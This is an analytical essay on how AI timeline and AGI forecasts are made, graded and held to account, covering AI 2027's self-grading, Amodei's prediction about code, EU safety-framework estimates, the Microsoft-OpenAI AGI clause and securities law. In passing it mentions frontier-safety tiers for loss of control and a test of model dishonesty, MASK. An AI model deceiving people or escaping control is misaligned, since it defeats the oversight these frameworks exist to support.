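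Trading in AGI contracts is thin. By June 2026, 504 people had traded a total of $78,000 on the Polymarket contract, and only about $9,000 was available to trade against. By comparison, The Information reported that people had bet nearly $10 million in a week on the release of an OpenAI model. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* says the most important questions, such as whether current methods will lead to AGI, take too long or are too hard to settle, while sports bets are easy and popular. On AI Digest's list, AGI had an 80% chance of arriving before 2039 but only a 78% chance of arriving before 2040, which is impossible. In a busy market, someone would have corrected the prices for an easy profit.

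Thin markets are also cheap to manipulate. A company that wanted investors to think AGI was close could probably push up a price with a few thousand dollars and then quote that price to them. Other traders would profit by correcting it, but only if they noticed and were willing to tie up their money. Inside information may be a worse problem for contracts on announcements, because the staff who draft OpenAI's statements can know the outcome before anyone else and even influence it.

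### Who ends up betting

People who bet on AI in public are mostly researchers, economists and forum users who already like making precise predictions. They also tend to admit defeat, as Christiano, Barnett and Besiroglu did. Their behavior doesn't show that betting would make an evasive person honest.

The executives whose words matter most rarely take part in bets or prediction markets. In 2022, after Elon Musk had said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus offered him a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk never publicly accepted. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* discusses a website where people register forecasts that others can challenge for money. It predicts that most of these forecasters would refuse, back out, delay or quibble over details if challenged.

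Refusing a bet is weak evidence of bluffing. Half a million dollars means almost nothing to Musk, but his critics would bring up a loss for years. An executive who bet on AGI might also be trading on inside information about the company. Some executives could say they have already bet billions by building data centers, but a data center can make money without AGI, so building one doesn't commit them to a date.

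Outsiders can turn an executive's remark into a market question without permission, but the price shows what traders believe and doesn't make the executive any more committed. An interviewer could still use the price to ask for a commitment. "Traders give your company a 26% chance of announcing AGI before 2028. Is that too high or too low?" is much harder to dodge than "When will we have AGI?", and even a one-word answer commits the executive to a probability above or below 26%.

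## What happens to forecasters who publish dated predictions?

On April 3, 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project made a kind of public commitment that most executives avoid. They published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about AI progress up to the end of 2027. In it, they complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and said they had tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible.

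Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. If a story has 20 independent details and each is 90% likely, there is only a 12% chance that all of them come true, so it makes more sense to ask how far off the story was than whether it was right.

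### How the authors graded 2025

AI 2027 describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. It also gives figures for the months before, so that readers could start checking the forecast before 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It uses a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that AI is advancing as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company's value reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

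| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was clearly wrong. They expected the best score to rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose only 2.5. They did better on revenue, which grew slightly faster than they had predicted.

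The forecasters also found that a graph they had shared, showing how long a software task AI would be able to complete, didn't match their model. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph but 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the model. Someone grading them from the graph would have concluded that they had predicted much faster progress than actually occurred, even though the model's prediction was about right.

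Overall, the forecasters put progress at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They could have reported 75%, the simple average of the 15 individual predictions, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. At 65%, the events they had predicted for 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

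The 65% was an average, and one important prediction fell much further short. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's effect on the speed of AI research was only 17% of what the authors had predicted for that point. Much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data center construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. A reply from the authors' side noted that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue measures usefulness to customers, but the story depends on AI speeding up research, so the 17% was the more worrying number.

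Even this unusually concrete forecast had vague parts. One reader complained that the authors took credit for predicting that companies would update their models "frequently", though they had never defined the word.

### What did "2027" mean?

When they published the story AI 2027, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They defined AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many people took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI in 2027.

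The title made this misreading easy. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 two months before publication, but the title stayed the same. Co-author Scott Alexander subtitled the launch post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The authors didn't add a note to the story's opening page explaining the difference between mode and median until November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication.

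A story written one period at a time may also miss the most likely date. Suppose AI has to pass through two stages, and each has a 40% chance of taking one year, 30% of taking two and 30% of taking three. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will have AI finish in two years. But if the stages are independent, that has only a 16% chance, because both stages must take one year. The most likely total is four years, at 33%, because delays can add up to it in several ways.

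The confusion became serious in January 2026, after the authors released a new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, though it also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published. A story in The Guardian ran under almost the same headline.

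The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different statistic from the new model. They had also treated the model's default dates as Kokotajlo's, although the website said that the defaults used Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of between two and three years rather than seven.

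The authors accepted part of the blame because they hadn't displayed their old medians or new mode prominently. They changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's assumptions, but the error persisted. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Both dates were wrong, and by then he had spent six months moving his forecast earlier.

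### The dates move back again

The authors now update their forecasts several times a year. One of their main milestones is the "automated coder", which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier:

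| Forecast made | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Not yet a milestone | Not yet a milestone | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The milestone describes a clear choice, but no company is likely to face that choice in public, so outsiders would have to guess which option its managers would prefer.

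In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again and raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% of the story's (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also admitted that none of their earlier forecasts had made clear whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Some of the forecasters had been assuming no deliberate slowdown, and from then on all their forecasts did. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score, because if governments do restrict AI, nobody will know when the milestones would otherwise have arrived.

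The blogger titotal had attacked the original model in June 2025. In one version, each doubling in the length of task that AI could complete took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months:

> 5 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50

The curve therefore reaches infinity in about four years whether AI starts with tasks that take an hour or a second. titotal argued that the evidence for such a curve was thin, so the model's early dates came mostly from its assumptions. A month later, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. By August 2026, the authors themselves had written that relying on task length had "huge weaknesses". They added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo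 slightly more confident.

That confidence lasted less than three months. In November, METR reported on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, after spending 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on a combined benchmark had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, so AI's contribution alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

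In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of the original story. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All of the authors now think that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody slows it down. 凤凰网 ran a Chinese headline saying that Kokotajlo had "changed his tune", so moving to an earlier date didn't protect him from that charge either.

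METR's estimate is less certain than the response to it might suggest. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how difficult the tests are assumed to be, and METR removed evidence about computing power from the public version of its report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people who changed their predicted dates after the report should have done so months earlier, because the AI companies had already described much the same thing.

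### The price of precision

Kokotajlo's experience gives other experts a reason to stay vague. He said "2027" with many qualifications and has had to explain the number ever since. Altman's "a few thousand days" is so vague that no reporter can accuse him of abandoning it. Good forecasters revise published numbers when the evidence changes, but many readers will see the revision as a retreat.

The authors could easily have avoided some of this by putting "our median is 2028 to 2031" in the first sentence and reporting the same statistic for the same milestone in every update. A title without a year would also have helped, though it would probably have attracted far less of the attention they wanted.

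Precision also brought benefits that a vague forecaster doesn't get. The authors had published their model and written down its assumptions, so critics could find faults in it and the authors learned which assumptions had failed. Kokotajlo also kept his audience despite the bad headlines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted him that November opposite Ege Erdil. Erdil gave AI about a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. For 2027, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence and Erdil expected robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, so listeners will soon be able to compare both predictions with what happens.

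### Who should do the grading?

Forecasters who grade their own predictions know what they meant, but they also choose which predictions to count. In its August update, the AI Futures Project stopped counting its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one it missed on SWE-bench, and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. This was defensible because old results are weak evidence of the current pace. But the estimated pace rose at the same time, and readers can't tell how much of the rise came from faster AI rather than the new method. The project could have settled this by also publishing the August score under February's rules.

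They were also tempted to excuse their largest error, which was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but AI seemed more prominent to them, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but people who work on AI all day are poor judges of how much everyone else thinks about it.

The *State of AI Report* scores the previous year's predictions in each annual edition. This fixed schedule stops the authors from waiting until their predictions look good, but it won't help with a prediction whose terms are undefined, such as "AGI 2027".

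Outsiders don't necessarily grade forecasts more harshly than the forecasters do. Forum users have scored several long forecasts, including "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. One of these reviews, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that nearly all of the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and that AI was only about a month behind the scenario. The forecasters later gave their own scenario a lower grade.

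Independent ledgers collect predictions from many people. By September 4, 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts, one as a hit and four as misses. The site deliberately picks the "loudest" forecasts, so its 20% hit rate doesn't show how often AI forecasts in general come true.

The ledger also changes some predictions to grade them. Its one hit is Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, but he had only put the chance above 16%. One of its misses is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The ledger graded this by whether radiologists had lost work, and noted that their number in the United States had risen by 17%. The increase does show that his advice to stop training radiologists was bad, but a hospital can employ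 more radiologists even if software reads scans better than they do. Two AI models independently checked the verdict and agreed with it, but their agreement adds little support if they applied the same doubtful rule.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

On March 10, 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

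This bold claim had a deadline of September 10, 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how likely he thought the outcome was. He could have given a probability, as he did in the same talk when he put "70 or 80 percent confidence" on AI matching Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years.

The prediction did not specify which code it covered, and reporters took it to mean all code. Fortune (2025) wrote that AI would write 90% of "all the code produced", and The Information also applied the prediction to all code. By that standard, it failed badly. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, cites figures for the share of code written by AI of about 25% at Google in late 2024 and 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025. The AI Forecast Ledger marked the prediction as missed and, on its news page, *The Wire*, linked it to claims about "most of the world's code".

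Amodei judged his prediction more favorably, saying in October 2025 that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then adding that this applied to many teams but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, concluded that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. Including single-use scripts would probably bring the share closer to 90%.

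Figures for the share of Anthropic's code written by AI remained confusing in 2026. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, put the share at "pretty much 100%" in January. Early that year, Amodei told Patel that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", but called it "a very weak criterion". By the middle of the year, The Decoder (2026) was reporting Anthropic's figure as just over 80% of production code, or over 90% if scripts and experiments were included. In its October filing for a public share sale, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, a figure LeMagIT used in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

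| Whose code? | Around the September 2025 deadline | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Missed by a wide margin | No reliable count |
| Anthropic's merged code | Missed, at about 50% | Over 80% by mid-year, probably over 90% by September |
| Anthropic's code, including throwaway scripts | Close, and hard to measure | Over 90% by mid-year |
| A few teams at Anthropic | Met | Met |

It is probably fairest to judge the prediction by Anthropic's merged code, since Amodei had the best information about his own company and merged code is what people usually mean by an engineer's output. If the filing's "code contributions" are roughly the same thing, AI took 15 to 18 months to reach 90% instead of three to six. By that measure, Amodei was wrong about the date but far closer than someone who expected it to take a decade.

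Redwood Research also estimated how much credibility Amodei should lose. It interpreted his words as a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months, and thought a sceptic would have gained a little over one "bit" of credit relative to him. A sceptic gains one bit by giving the actual result twice the probability that Amodei did. A sceptic who gave a 75% chance of a miss, against Amodei's 35%, would have gained about 1.1 bits. This penalty is modest, and Redwood Research was more troubled by Amodei saying the prediction had come true without clearly correcting himself.

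A few more words in March 2025 would have prevented most of the argument:

> I think there is a 65% chance that, in August 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merges. A line counts as AI's if an AI wrote it and no person changed it before merging. Data generated for training models doesn't count. An outside auditor will publish the figure by October 1.

Some ambiguity would remain because AI can produce a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, which raises its share of code without making engineers much faster. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. Someone who cared about productivity would need a second prediction, about how long engineers take to finish their projects.

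Harsh grading could discourage executives from making dated predictions. Redwood Research worried about this and promised to make a point of praising chief executives who make meaningful short-term ones. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, it gave Anthropic some credit for predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027, then tried to define the term precisely enough that the prediction could be proven wrong. It had also warned that Anthropic might be slow to admit a mistake if powerful AI didn't arrive on time. With the deadline months away, Anthropic could address that concern by saying now which definition it accepts.

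## Can laws and contracts make companies commit to forecasts?

Bets, surveys and tournaments only reach people who agree to take part. Laws and contracts can reach companies that would rather not name a date. The European Union has already started asking for dates. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and those that sign its safety chapter promise to estimate when their models will become more dangerous.

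### What the EU asks for

The English text of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, requires each signatory to write a safety framework that sorts risks into measurable tiers. The risks include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. For each risk with tiers, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

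The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. This is more than most executives offer in public. But the company does not have to attach a probability to a range, so "2027 to 2032" could be as ambiguous as Hassabis's "two to three years". The company also decides for itself whether a model has passed a tier.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company could be more exact. It has blanks for the dates by which the company thinks passing the next tier is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It also suggests tiers that outsiders could test. For example, a model reaches the cyberattack tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. A company that filled in the blanks might write:

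> We estimate a 40% probability of exceeding our current highest tier for cyberattacks within 12 months. 10th percentile: 4 months. 50th percentile: 16 months. 90th percentile: 60 months.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, gets the unredacted framework within five business days of the company approving it. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information.

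The Code's measure on estimates sets no penalty for a wrong estimate, and the Code describes information about future developments as "subject to change". The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could start enforcing the rules in August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model. A company might therefore face enforcement for giving no estimate, but probably not for giving an honest one that proved wrong. The lack of a penalty for errors is sensible, because fines would push companies toward ranges of several decades, but companies also gain nothing from being accurate.

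Companies can base their estimates on surveys and joint forecasts. If they all submit the same joint forecast, the AI Office won't learn what each company knows about its own unreleased models, and that knowledge is the best reason to ask them. The office may also struggle to use what it gets. The experts who led the drafting warned in 2025 that nobody at the office was responsible for following frontier AI developments, and recommended a foresight unit. Such a unit could also check the companies' forecasts against what happens.

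The Code binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice and could improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, publicly summarizes the framework OpenAI wrote for the EU. It describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but gives no dates for them. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk "exploratory".

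The missing dates would be very informative. A model reaches OpenAI's third tier for loss of control if it is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. OpenAI's president calls AGI "fuzzy", but an estimate of when the company will have such a model would be close to an AGI forecast.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't give dates either. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the levels that Google considers dangerous. A model that crosses one triggers a warning that a dangerous level "may be reached in the foreseeable future". The warning is useful, but it gives neither a probability nor a deadline. Google doesn't present the document as its EU framework, so it may have given the AI Office estimates elsewhere. OpenAI's full framework may also contain estimates. Outsiders can't check whether any of these estimates exist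 or how good they are.

As Anthropic explains, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier AI to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require them to estimate when those risks will arise.

Even a published date would be hard to check if the tier were vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that most thresholds were descriptions rather than measurements. xAI, an exception, promised that its models would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and would be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the tests could check these limits, but xAI hadn't tied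 them to any particular disaster, so even an accurate prediction of a MASK score wouldn't help anyone judge when an AI might escape control.

A company's caution also affects when it passes a tier. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore report passing the same tier a year apart, and each company's estimate of when it will pass a tier is partly a forecast of how cautious it will be.

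The tiers can also change before the date arrives. Google published four versions of its framework in under two years, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions since September 2023. The EU Code requires companies to log these changes, which helps, but someone still has to judge each estimate by the wording in force when the company made it.

### A contract that depended on AGI

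Microsoft and OpenAI had much more reason to define AGI carefully, because money depended on it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows what happened next:

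| Date | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter: AI that beats humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 | AI able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest |
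| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

The charter's definition was too loose for this purpose. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from delaying it, so they could have argued over its wording. The $100 billion test was more specific, but the figure had little to do with intelligence. It was the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. If they had been entitled to half as much, an AI that could earn half as much would have counted as AGI.

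The profit test still left room for argument, because OpenAI's systems only needed the "ability" to generate the profit. The two companies could have disagreed for years about whether the systems had that ability before any profits came in.

The expert panel was a better judge than either company, since OpenAI could no longer decide by itself whether it had achieved AGI. But the panel needed a definition of AGI to apply. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition in their contract hadn't changed, and outsiders knew it only from press reports.

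Two months later, OpenAI announced a new agreement. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that this phrase ended the AGI condition. After nearly seven years, the companies had replaced that condition with two fixed dates and a payment cap, all of which can be verified.

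Outsiders can't tell from this deal whether OpenAI expected to reach AGI before 2030. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early if it reached AGI before then, perhaps because it thought that was unlikely. But it also got a cap on its payments and an end to Microsoft's exclusive license, and nobody outside the negotiations knows how much each concession was worth.

The change did make it less risky for OpenAI to talk about AGI. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I think we're there" about four months after the clause ended, when, as he noted, no contract depended on the term anymore. Under the old agreement, that statement might have started a dispute worth billions of dollars. The timing doesn't prove that the clause had kept OpenAI quiet, since Astra was also much stronger than its predecessors. But the episode suggests that high stakes make people careful about claiming AGI while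 also giving them reason to define it in their own favor.

### Why investors get warnings

American shareholders often sue when a company's prediction fails and its share price falls. Congress worried that these lawsuits would stop companies from making predictions, so its Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements.

The safe harbor protects a company from shareholder lawsuits in two main situations. One is when the company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. The other is when shareholders can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

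Companies therefore attach long lists of warnings to their forecasts. An AI company might mention chip shortages, new regulations and stronger competitors. Courts expect the warnings to fit the company's real situation but don't expect a probability for each one. An investor can read ten pages of risks without learning whether the company thinks its forecast has a 90% or a 40% chance of coming true.

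The law allows companies to make exact forecasts. "We see a 60% chance that our AI will do most of our research by the end of 2028" can get the same protection from lawsuits as "we expect rapid progress", and it might even be easier to defend, because missing the date doesn't show that the 60% was false. But the vague version hardly needs that protection. American courts usually dismiss lawsuits over general optimism, or "puffery", because they assume that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A company lawyer choosing between the two sentences will probably pick the vague one.

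The safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings, such as the one Anthropic filed for in October 2026. Courts can still take a company's warnings into account, but a company going public has even more reason to keep dated forecasts out of its prospectus.

The estimates that companies give the EU's AI Office could make it riskier for them to tell different audiences different things. Suppose an executive tells investors that AI will outperform the best human experts "within two years", while the company's confidential estimate for the AI Office gives a median of 2034 for the same ability. If shareholders obtained that estimate in a lawsuit, they could use it as evidence that the executive didn't believe what he said.

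### OpenAI's research intern

Companies sometimes announce goals with dates even when no law requires it. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail.

A company can sensibly aim for something it has only a 30% chance of achieving, so a goal isn't a forecast. Altman didn't give a probability, but his dates were clear, and he deserves credit for admitting that OpenAI might miss them. This was a big improvement on his earlier "few thousand days".

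The first deadline has now passed, but it is hard to say whether OpenAI met it, because Altman didn't specify a test for what counts as an "intern". When Astra launched that September, OpenAI's Aidan Clark said it was the company's first release in which earlier models had played a significant role in supervising training, according to a report that Siegler quotes. A human intern might well help supervise a training run, but most research interns are also expected to take a question, run experiments and write up what they found.

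OpenAI could have made the goal checkable by basing it on what its human interns do:

> By September 30, 2026, an AI will complete at least 20 of 40 projects that OpenAI gave to human research interns in 2025, with no more help than the interns received. Three outside researchers will judge the results without knowing which are the AI's.

OpenAI still has time to write something similar for its 2028 goal, using projects that took its experienced researchers several months.

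### Would a public register help?

Medical researchers have to register many clinical trials before they know the results, which makes it harder for them to hide failures or quietly change what they were testing. AI companies could file dated forecasts with an independent body, which would keep the original wording and later publish what happened.

The easiest starting point would be the estimates that the EU's signatories have already promised to make. The AI Office could publish each estimate after two years, next to the date the company passed the tier, if it did. This would require the companies' agreement or a change to the confidentiality rules, but no new forecasts.

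Companies have a fair argument for some secrecy. If a company published an estimate that it will pass the next cyberattack tier in four months, its rivals would learn a lot about an unreleased model and might cut corners to catch up. Publishing the estimate two years later would reveal much less, but investors and other governments couldn't use it when they needed it most.

Companies might also protect themselves with very wide ranges. A scoring rule can discourage this. Gneiting and Raftery describe one for ranges that a forecaster is 80% sure of, with a 10% chance of falling outside on each side. The penalty is the width of the range, plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. If a company passes a tier after 20 months, three possible ranges would score as follows:

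| Range | Width | Miss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | 6 | 8 months | 86 |
| 6 to 36 months | 30 | None | 30 |
| 1 to 120 months | 119 | None | 119 |

The widest range gets the worst score, even though it contains the right answer. A company that didn't care about its score could still file "1 to 120 months", but the published penalty would make this obvious.

Boilerplate is harder to prevent, because there is no formula for distinguishing a thoughtful explanation from one a lawyer copied from last year. A register could limit each explanation to 300 words and require the company to name one result, expected within a year, that would move its median by at least six months. If the result came in and the median didn't move, the company would have to explain why.

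A compulsory register would face legal trouble in the United States, where companies could argue that making them publish opinions about the future violates their freedom of speech. A voluntary one would mostly attract companies that are already fairly open. The government could instead ask for forecasts when it buys AI systems, since a company that wants the contract has a reason to answer.

Outside testers should decide when a company has passed a tier, no matter who runs the register. Otherwise, a company that had predicted it would pass in 16 months could make its forecast come true by delaying its tests or interpreting the results generously.
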